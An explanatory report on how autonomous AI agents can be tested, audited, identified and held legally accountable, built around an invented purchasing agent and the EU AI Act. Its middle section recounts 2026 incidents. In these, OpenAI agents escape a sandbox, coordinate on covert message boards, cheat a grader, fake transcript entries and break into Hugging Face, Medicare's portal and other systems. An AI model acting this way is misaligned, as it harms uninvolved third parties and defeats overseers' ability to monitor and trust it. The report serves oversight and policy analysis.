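# Testing, auditing and legal accountability for autonomous AI agents

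## What is an AI agent, and what do testing, auditing and accountability mean for one?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal. A chatbot returns text and waits for the next question, while an agent built on the same model can open a mailbox, query a database, run code or move money, then use the result to decide what to do next. Companies now use agents to write software, answer customers, screen job applicants and process invoices, often with nobody approving the individual steps. Because those steps can harm people outside the company, regulators and researchers have begun to ask how outsiders could test agents, inspect the firms behind them, learn of failures and decide who pays for the damage.

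There is no single accepted definition of an AI agent. The *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, a programme of the US standards agency NIST, describes agents as AI "capable of autonomous actions". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the EU's AI Act has no legal category of "agent". They define an agent by its function, as a system that breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan according to what happens. They think tool use separates an agent most sharply from a bare language model. For example, a language model can recommend paying an invoice but needs a tool to pay it.

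### What an agent consists of

Sources list an agent's parts differently. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists four: the model, the harness (instructions and guardrails), the tools, and the environment where the agent runs. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, adds memory, controls and logs. For oversight, it helps to treat an agent as a model plus instructions, tools, credentials, memory and a place to run. Credentials are listed separately from tools because a payment tool is harmless without a login authorized to make payments.

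Suppose an invented manufacturing company has a purchasing agent that reads the purchasing department's email, logs in to suppliers' websites and pays invoices of up to $5,000. Larger invoices go to a manager. With a different model, the agent may get better at reading smudged scans and worse at spotting forgeries. Without the instruction to compare each invoice with a purchase order, it may pay any invoice that arrives. If its narrow payment tool were replaced with control of a web browser, it could do whatever a person could do with that browser, according to IMDA's account of such "computer use" agents. With read-only credentials, it could only advise. If it keeps notes from week to week, a false account number that it stored in March can misdirect a payment in June. Where the agent runs also matters. Anthropic observes that the same agent can reach different data on a corporate laptop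 inside a company network than on a personal phone.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The $5,000 limit narrows the purchasing agent's action-space but doesn't affect how freely it can decide to make a $4,900 payment.

The software around a model can affect how well an agent performs. Engineers often use "harness" for all the software that connects a model to its tools and memory, a broader meaning than Anthropic's. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, written for the United Nations University, argues that testing a model alone is not enough to assess a deployed agent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that the model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of software-engineering problems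 under a standard harness and 55.4% under Anthropic's own Claude Code. In a study closer to the purchasing agent's work, *OfficePrism*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) built 420 simulated office tasks across seven business functions, including finance and procurement, and ran ten models through the same five harnesses. The gap between a model's best and worst harness had a median of 8.6 percentage points and reached 15.4.

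Those gaps probably overstate the effect, because the OfficePrism team ran each combination only once. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, also reran the same harness with nothing changed. On 45 hard coding tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. They still found real effects in particular pairings of harness and model. One harness scored 8 to 9 points below its rivals with one model and 14 points above one of them with another. Nobody could have predicted those effects from the model's score, which is a better reason to test the assembled agent than any average effect. All of these scores measure whether an agent finishes its work, not whether it stays within its authority.

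### One task, step by step

Suppose a parts supplier emails an invoice for $3,400.

1. The agent opens the message and the attachment. No person approves this.
2. It extracts the amount, order number and bank details, then looks up the purchase order, which says $3,150. No approval.
3. It logs in to the supplier's website under the company's account and finds a notice about freight surcharges. No approval.
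4. It concludes that the surcharge explains the difference and treats the invoice as valid. No approval.
5. The invoice gives a new bank account, so the agent updates the supplier's record. No approval.
6. It pays $3,400, which is under the limit. No approval.
7. It emails a confirmation to the supplier and stores a note that this supplier adds freight. No approval.
8. On Friday a manager receives a summary in which the payment is one line among two hundred. A person has now had a chance to look.

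A person made only one decision covering the first seven steps, months earlier, by setting the limit at $5,000. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, from reviewing every action to only observing and possibly auditing afterwards. The purchasing agent is at the level between "collaborate" and "observe", where people approve only critical steps, such as IMDA's example of a payment above a set amount. For payments below that amount, the company is at the observing level, even if its policy documents call it something else.

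More approvals would help only up to a point. Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated requests when a task needs dozens of actions, and its coding product now lets people approve a whole plan up front. In the case above, though, a plan approved before the agent opened the email could not have mentioned the new bank account. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale and recommends reserving approval for points such as irreversible or unusual actions, so step 5 would be a good place to require it.

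### The parties and the stages

The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer, here the manufacturer, puts the agent to work and gives it tools and permissions. The user is the purchasing clerk who gives it tasks and reads its summaries. Affected third parties include the suppliers and anyone else whose data or bank details appear in the mailbox. They may not know that an agent is involved.

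Often a software vendor builds an agent on the developer's model and sells it to the deployer. EU law calls this vendor the system provider. Other companies make the tools the agent uses. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a "many-hands problem", in which control and knowledge are so scattered that no participant sees the whole risk, and notes that toolmakers mostly fall outside the AI Act's categories. Researchers maintain an AI Agent Index because even finding out which agents exist takes effort.

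A model goes through training, testing, internal deployment, release and use. During training, the developer saves versions of the model at different points, called checkpoints, and may test several of them. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff use the model within the company, often before the public can buy it. Release makes the model available to vendors and deployers, who then build agents and use them. The stages overlap, since testing continues after release and a developer may train a released model further. A model can also cause harm before release, because even during testing or internal use it can affect outside systems once someone gives it a network connection and suitable tools.

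### Test, audit, report, investigation, claim

Suppose the new bank account in step 5 belonged to a fraudster. People could respond to that risk, or to the loss, in five ways.

| | Question | When | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | What does the agent do under chosen conditions? | Before use, and again after changes | Testers send forged invoices to a copy of the system and count how many it pays |
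| Audit | Do the system and the organisation meet stated claims or criteria? | Before or during use, once or repeatedly | An assessor checks the company's claim that it verifies every new bank account, then signs a conclusion |
| Incident report | What happened, and who needs to know? | Soon after the event | The company tells its bank, its vendor and any authority the law names |
| Investigation | Why did it happen? | After the event comes to light | Investigators trace the payment back to the email and the missing check |
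| Liability claim | Who must pay for the harm? | After the loss | The unpaid supplier demands its money, and the company tries to recover it from the vendor |

People use these terms loosely, especially "audit". *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) adopts a recent book's definition of an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that apply to an AI system. Independence is central to some definitions. When a product team examines its own product, Diakopoulos prefers the terms "evaluation" or "assurance". A test can supply evidence for an audit, but testing an agent with a batch of forged invoices doesn't show an assessor whether the company acts on the results.

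None of the five amounts to accountability by itself. According to Diakopoulos, audits produce information that regulators, courts or citizens' groups then have to understand and use. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ideas that are often confused. Accountability is the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility if it did not. A system is auditable if it keeps enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is reconstructing events from that evidence. In the paper's example, an office agent reads customer records and sends an email that discloses something it should not have. If the log lacks a field that the policy depends on, such as whether a person approved the message, an auditor can't determine whether the agent complied, however many other events the log contains.

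### Why rules for advisory systems fit agents badly

Much AI regulation developed around systems that advise people. For example, a program scores a loan application and a loan officer reads the score and decides, so the law can focus on whether the score is accurate and the officer is competent. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents break the assumption behind it that an AI system is a static object whose effects pass through a human user.

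Agents act in a sequence of steps that isn't fixed beforehand. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) calls this sequence the execution path and observes that what a step means for governance depends on the steps before it. Updating a supplier's bank details is routine clerical work, but doing it because of an unverified email and then paying is how invoice fraud succeeds. Errors can also carry into later steps. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure and then orders far too much stock. In the OfficePrism tests, the median pass rate fell from 83.8% on tasks with one direct request to 56.6% on tasks that combined several elements, such as filtering, conditional actions and checks. The harder tasks also had longer instructions, so the longer sequence of steps may not explain the whole drop.

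An agent can also hand work to other agents. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records agent B's call to an outside service but omits that agent A started the task, so an auditor sees only the last step. An agent's actions may also affect outsiders, whom no clause in a customer contract protects. Anthropic has assessed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to third parties' real systems.

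An agent can also change after a company approves it. Popular harnesses ship more than two releases a day, according to earlier research cited by Liu and Han, so an agent approved on Monday may be running on different software by Wednesday. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system can turn a deployer into a provider, with a provider's duties. It is hard to decide when an agent that adapts as it works has been substantially modified. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently satisfy the Act.

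Article 14, the Act's rule on human oversight, shows the misfit most clearly. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can monitor them, override them and stop them in a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues object that an agent may work too fast for anyone to follow and that some actions, such as a completed transfer to a fraudster, leave no safe state to return to. They also find that deployers, who are closest to the agent's daily work, have no clear duty to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to the purchasing agent at all, because the taxonomy in Nannini and colleagues classifies finance agents as high-risk when they assess creditworthiness, and this one only pays bills. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

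Both teams agree that the Act covers agents in principle. Nannini and colleagues are more hopeful about working within it, and propose that providers start by listing every action the agent can take in the outside world, the data it moves, the systems it touches and the people it affects. This seems practical for a purchasing agent with a mailbox, some supplier logins and a payment tool, but much less so for an agent with free use of a browser, because its possible actions have no obvious limit.

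### The developer and the deployed agent

Oversight of AI agents covers both the company that develops the model and the deployed agent, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. Overseeing the developer means examining how it tests its models, what it lets them do internally, and whether it reports failures, while overseeing a deployed agent means examining that system with its particular tools, credentials and limits. EU law reflects this distinction. According to Nannini and colleagues, when an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the law regulates the model and the system separately, with separate duties for the model's provider and for the provider and deployer of the system.

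The AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to models and systems with certain capabilities or intended uses, while California and New York attach theirs to large developers. Gardhouse and colleagues note that targeting large developers avoids some of the trouble of classifying each agent but may miss capable agents from smaller firms. Neither approach would necessarily reach the manufacturer, which could give its purchasing agent unlimited authority to pay even if the agent's developer has excellent security and candid test reports. An assessor who finds that the purchasing agent has tight limits and a careful manager still doesn't know whether the developer is running an unreleased model internally with no one watching.

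## What went wrong with AI agents in 2026?

The best-documented agent failure of 2026 involved an unreleased model inside OpenAI. In July, while the company was testing how well its models can hack, roughly 700 of its agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two detailed accounts are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research.

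### The test and the missed warnings

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a known security flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI runs the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and without some of the safeguards used in its public products, to measure the most a model can do. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents, and didn't intend to release it.

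ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to complete as instructed. This was unintended, and it left thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days, with no legitimate way to pass. The exact number of agents OpenAI launched is uncertain. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Yuqing Liu, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told the US Senate it was about 10,000. METR's written report gives a figure in the tens of thousands.

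OpenAI had seen signs of trouble since May. On May 8 an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through an internal service that supplies agents with software packages, but failed. Four days later another agent left a note in that service asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found the notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By May 26 some agents were getting onto the internet, and around then an internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden access.

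On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the run and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. It continued until July 4, when the agents' traffic knocked out the service. Responders then discovered the takeover, shut the service down and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

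OpenAI's responders identified a message board, but more than a week later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realize that it existed or that communication between agents was significant. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

### From message board to break-in

The July cleanup erased the old board, and on July 8 agents built new ones in the replacement service. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

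The agents also divided up the work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. When an agent had little budget left, others sometimes recruited it for experiments likely to ruin its own task, because the results would help everyone else. METR believes the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone.

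Most of this effort went into cheating. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text without completing the tasks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected a grader to check how they had obtained the text. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have earned full marks by submitting the text. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool the grader they expected, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

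On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. By the following afternoon agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's production servers. In under 13 hours they went from one compromised machine to administrator-level access in several computing clusters. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took some internal data and credentials for other company systems. Along the way they used an account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name, and broke into a customer's application at the cloud provider Modal.

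OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. METR thinks they mainly wanted clues about the grader, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. If METR is right, protecting the answers better would not have removed the reason for the attack. METR also found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group.

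Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack, so it can't have stopped them in response. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

### Attempts to hide the cheating

The agents tried to falsify their transcripts because they expected a grader to read them. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied were clearly interested in tampering. Earlier counts, which used looser criteria, gave about 50%. Some agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of METR's set, contain such faked entries.

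All the fakes that METR found were small trials, and the agents' written reasoning about them was always about the automated grader, never human overseers. Painter told senators, more starkly, that the agents spent days trying to conceal their cheating. Both descriptions fit the evidence, although "conceal" may suggest a plot against OpenAI's staff that METR did not find. One episode does look like an attempt to mislead people. An agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a false, harmless-sounding description. The change never went into use.

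METR's findings on motive and concealment are less certain than the basic sequence of events. It had six days on OpenAI's premises to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read much of the material. METR reports that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and can't rule out that the model lied. More sophisticated tampering could also have escaped notice. The break-in itself is better established, because Hugging Face's own investigation found some of the same credentials and the same outside account.

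### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data. On July 19 OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in its research systems, and a day later investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI told Hugging Face what it suspected and made a public announcement on July 21.

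Agents set off the July 19 alert by moving on to OpenAI's own infrastructure, not by attacking Hugging Face. Without that alert, OpenAI might have learned of its role in the attack from Hugging Face's investigators. OpenAI reported shutting down the affected family of models by July 23, but found another checkpoint and shut it down on July 29.

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the conduct. METR thinks those products' filters would probably have blocked many of the actions, though it did not assess this.

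### The other cases

In an earlier incident, OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks (Nolan, 2026). On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also reports a new internal process for raising safety problems.

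A week later Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual public safeguards, to research medical spending. On June 19, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. Albanese said more cautiously that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth,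 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected.

OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12, while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It did not tell Services Australia, the responsible agency, until September 10, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff first looked at the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Albanese criticised OpenAI's response (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the Australian government added to it.

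Other developers' models have behaved in similar ways. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had gained internet access from a partner's test environment and compromised systems at three organisations. The evidence on Google's Gemini is thinner. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026), a short trade-press summary, reports that a Gemini model also escaped a test environment and accessed real systems. It is not entirely clear from the summary whether Gemini itself reached three companies or whether that figure also covers Claude.

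OpenAI's agents also overstepped in outside tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute revealed on August 4 that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions during its cybersecurity tests. Both actions involved real accounts and services outside the test, and the agents didn't need to take either action to complete their task.

The table compares five cases, counting OpenAI's loss of its package service in June separately from the attack on Hugging Face.

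| Case | Stage | Who was affected | Who discovered it | Time to discovery | Time to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package service | Internal test, safeguards reduced | OpenAI | OpenAI | 9 days, after staff misjudged an alert on the first | About 6 to 8 weeks |
| Hugging Face | Internal test, safeguards reduced | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and a user of an unnamed service | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | About 2 days for Hugging Face, 9 for OpenAI | 5 days by Hugging Face, 10 by OpenAI |
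| Medicare portal | Internal run, without the usual public safeguards | Services Australia | OpenAI, in a later review | Up to 54 days | 97 days |
| DSEwiki | Unclear | The wiki's operators and users | Outside researchers, though OpenAI staff already knew | Unclear | Months, after press reports |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | Outside test | Outside accounts and services | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear (disclosed August 4) |

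### What the cases have in common

Most of these agents were in a test or an internal run, with weaker safeguards than a paying customer would get. The agent in the Medicare case was doing ordinary research into public spending, and the one that tried to get around its restrictions in May was filling in a spreadsheet. These cases suggest that the problem is not confined to hacking tests, where developers ask for aggressive behaviour and remove safeguards.

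In each of the OpenAI cases, an agent worked around an obstacle. The obstacles were a missing file, an impossible task and an agency that would not release its data. Agents in everyday use regularly meet obstacles like these. Their safeguards may stop them from responding in the same way, but none of these cases tested that.

The incidents also harmed outsiders. Hugging Face and Services Australia had not helped design the tests or runs, and neither had agreed to be a target.

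### The Senate hearing

These cases reached Congress on September 30, when a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI". The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026) lists witnesses from METR, Georgetown University, the AI testing organisation Apollo Research and the industrial security company Dragos. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation. The day before the hearing, an advocacy group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

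Painter testified that the break-in was "just an offshoot" of the agents' larger effort to cheat. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "warning shots" and recommended independent testing throughout a model's development. He also warned that future incidents could be harder to investigate. METR could reconstruct the agents' motives because they reasoned in mostly readable English, but Hobbhahn said that the year before, researchers had already seen an OpenAI model whose reasoning people could not fully understand, and he knew of no reliable technical solution.

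Hawley argued that companies should pay for damage their systems cause. Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst feared that the United States would fall behind China if it slowed down alone. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that the Chinese government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let agents operate without controls.

Kurt Gaudette of Dragos told senators about an attempted intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system pointed the attacker to the network that controls the utility's equipment, then tried thousands of passwords. None worked, because the utility no longer used the default passwords. Unlike in the Hugging Face attack, a person set out to do harm and the AI system helped.

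### How common are such incidents?

The public record is too incomplete to establish what went wrong with AI agents in 2026. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, pointed out that many incidents may never become public. Developers disclose most of the ones that do, because they keep large archives of their agents' runs and have staff to search them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its archive. A manufacturer with a purchasing agent probably has nothing comparable, so the shortage of cases from everyday business use may be due more to who is looking for incidents than to how those agents behave.

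The pace of disclosure is also a poor guide to how often incidents happen. The burst of reports in September followed the exposure of the wiki incident and OpenAI's retrospective reviews, and the Medicare breach was already three months old by then. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised agent activity and was spending $500,000 a day on its investigation, according to Cross. In the newsletter post *AI*, which draws on reporting by Axios, Parekh (2026) puts the number of episodes under examination at OpenAI and Anthropic in the tens of thousands. Some of those may turn out to be trivial. Dividing them by OpenAI's billions of runs would give a tiny but meaningless rate, because the count includes Anthropic's episodes and neither company had completed its review.

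Even for the Hugging Face attack, the participation rate depends on which agents one counts. About 7% took part if OpenAI launched 10,000 agents, and less than 4% if it launched more than 20,000. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

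## Who can see which agents are deployed and what they are doing?

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, the traces on the company's servers showed what the intruding agents had done, but not who was responsible for them.

Outsiders may want to know which agents exist, whose agent took a particular action, or what agents do in aggregate, and each question requires different evidence. A company choosing a product wants a catalogue with test results. Hugging Face needed the name of whoever was behind a particular agent's actions. A central bank worried about automated payments may need only totals.

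### Which agents exist?

The AI Agent Index is a detailed public catalogue, but it covers only 30 products. To compile *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose agents that were publicly available by the end of 2025, needed little supervision, and had a large following or a prominent developer. For each agent they looked up 45 facts, such as which company develops it, when it asks for approval and how it identifies itself to websites. They relied on public documents, websites and demos and ran no tests of their own. A second annotator reviewed every entry, and developers had four weeks to send corrections. Developers sent substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

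The biggest gaps concern safety. Eight of the 45 facts are about safety, and the team found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries across the 30 agents. For 25 agents, developers disclose no results from internal safety tests. Only four agents have their own safety documentation, separate from that of the underlying model. Business platforms, which a manufacturer might use to build a purchasing agent, had the highest share of empty safety entries, at 66%. An empty entry doesn't prove that a developer skipped the work, since the team could see only what developers had published.

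The Index also lists products rather than deployments, so one entry for a platform can stand for any number of agents at different companies. Its selection rules exclude specialised agents and those that companies keep for internal use. The purchasing agent would not appear, and neither would the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### What do agents do in aggregate?

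Another way to study agents is to count the tools that people publish for them. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, counted tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside software. Developers bundle these tools into programs called MCP servers. Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery, then used an AI model to discard entries that weren't real servers. That left 19,388 servers containing 177,436 tools, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. The model then sorted the tools by whether they let an agent read data, analyse it or change something. Human experts agreed with 81% of those labels.

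About 67% of the tools were for software development and other IT work, and servers for this work accounted for 90% of downloads. Tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. The project included a trial for Britain's financial authorities, who wanted early warning of agents that make payments. Stein counted 47 public servers with payment tools in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026.

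Those downloads are a rough guide to use. Each one records an installation, so a tool that a company installs once and runs all day counts the same as one that a programmer tries and forgets. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and the figures leave out private tools, remotely hosted servers and the ready-made connectors inside chatbots. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect developers' experiments. The method also works worst for general-purpose tools, which matter most. A payment tool has an obvious purpose, but an agent can use a browser tool for anything from reading the news to emptying a bank account. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads.

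Companies that run models or agents have better data because they process the requests themselves. The table shows some of their figures, which Stein compiled and sorted by occupation, alongside the download data. Anthropic's API lets other companies' software use its models, and OpenRouter is a marketplace for models from many developers.

| Data | What it counts | Period | Computer and mathematical work | Office and administrative work |
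|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent | Queries | July to October 2025 | 30.4% | 5.0% |
| Anthropic's API | Usage | November 2025 | 51.7% | 15.1% |
| OpenRouter | Text processed | May to November 2025 | 58.0% | 3.0% |
| Public agent tools | Downloads | November 2024 to February 2026 | 92.0% | 1.1% |

Software work is prominent in every source, but its share varies widely between them. Office work, which includes much of what a purchasing agent does, is almost absent from the download data but makes up about a seventh of use on Anthropic's API. Some of the company figures also include ordinary chatbot traffic. On OpenRouter, for example, tool use accounted for only about 15% of the text processed by late 2025. By Stein's count, downloads of agent tools grew from 80,000 to 14 million in about a year, so the figures are already old.

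Outsiders can't check these company figures or run their own analyses of the data. Each company chooses the categories and sees only its own customers. None of the figures shows whether agents stayed within their authority.

### How does an agent identifier work?

For a parts supplier to know whose agent has just logged in, the agent needs an identifier, a label or credential that ties its actions to a particular agent and to whoever is responsible for it. Catalogues and usage studies don't provide this information. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that identifiers be attached to some of an agent's outputs, such as purchases. The simplest kind would disclose only that an agent was involved. A unique identifier could be used to trace the agent's user, deployer and developer, and could come with an "agent card" containing further information.

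A few months later, Chan (2024) argued in *IDs for AI Systems* that each instance of a system, such as one chat session, should have its own ID, much as each Boeing 747 has its own registration. This matters for agents because two companies can run the same product with different permissions, and the supplier could not tell from a product ID which company to call.

An identifier must also work outside the company that issues it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which are meaningful only inside one organisation's systems, from global ones that anybody on the internet can refer to. The manufacturer's IT department may know its agent as number 14, but the supplier needs an identifier it can look up.

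The most concrete scheme for websites is the signed web request. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe it in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It works roughly like this:

1. **Issue.** The agent's operator creates two linked cryptographic keys, a private one that makes signatures and a public one that checks them.
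2. **Binding.** The operator publishes the public key at a web address it controls. That address is the identifier, so the operator can replace the key without losing its reputation.
3. **Presentation.** With each request, the agent sends a signature, the times when it was made and will expire, and the address of the public key.
4. **Checking.** The website fetches the key from that address, checks the signature and keeps a copy of the key for next time. It can then log, limit or block that address.
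5. **Revocation.** The operator removes the key from the address. A website stops accepting the key once it fetches the list again.

Older methods are easier to fake or misread. Browsers and other programs send websites a short text label called a user-agent string, but any program can copy another's label. IP addresses often belong to a cloud company that rents them to many customers. Even so, Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents they studied had a published, stable label and address range. Six used labels resembling the Chrome browser's. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

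According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature shows that somebody holding the key signed the message. It does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and start using a new one. To link the agent more firmly to a legal person, someone must check which company the address belongs to. McConvey (2026) reports in *Agents are going rogue* that GLEIF, the foundation behind a global system of company identifiers, is among the organisations working on verifiable trust for agents.

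The basic signature covers the name of the website, but it doesn't cover the contents of a request either. Anyone who captures a signed request can therefore reuse the signature on that website with different contents until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Operators can also sign the contents, and they probably should for a purchase order, because otherwise the signature can't show whether the agent ordered 500 brackets or 5,000.

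### The purchasing agent at a supplier's website

Suppose the purchasing agent has no identifier and logs in with a clerk's username and password. The supplier sees a familiar customer using what looks like Chrome. When an order for 5,000 brackets arrives, the supplier can bill the manufacturer, but neither company can tell from the login whether the clerk or the agent placed it. If the agent gets stuck and reloads a page thousands of times, the supplier may block the account, which would also lock out the clerk.

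NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, describes this kind of credential sharing as a common way to give agents access. It warns that sharing leaves gaps in accountability and recommends giving each agent its own credentials, linked to the person or system operating it.

If the agent has its own credentials and signs its requests, the supplier can tell it apart from the clerk. The supplier can then let the agent read invoices but require a person to confirm unusually large orders. If the agent misbehaves, the supplier can block it without affecting the clerk's access and contact whoever controls the address. That may be the software vendor, whose address could cover agents at hundreds of companies, so the supplier would still need the login to identify the customer.

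Identification would not have prevented the invoice fraud described earlier. The agent would have paid the fraudster with its credentials in perfect order.

Some operators also have reasons not to disclose their agents, because a website that recognises agents can block them. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that an agent that compares prices and buys without looking at advertisements threatens some companies' business models. Amazon took Perplexity to court after objecting that Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching content for a user works "just like a human assistant", which would mean that a website has no more right to know about the agent than about a human assistant.

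### Where do the standards stand?

The signed-request draft, whose authors work at Cloudflare and Google, was still unfinished in September 2026. According to the blog post *web-bot-auth*, the IETF group was due to submit finished specifications by April 30, and Cloudflare already checks such signatures for websites it protects. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a companion draft from May, would let operators publish an agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. Its registry would list the fields permitted on a card, not the agents themselves.

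NIST is at an earlier stage. In its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks what information an agent's identity should contain, whether an identity should last for only one task, and how to issue and revoke keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In October, Booth followed with design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

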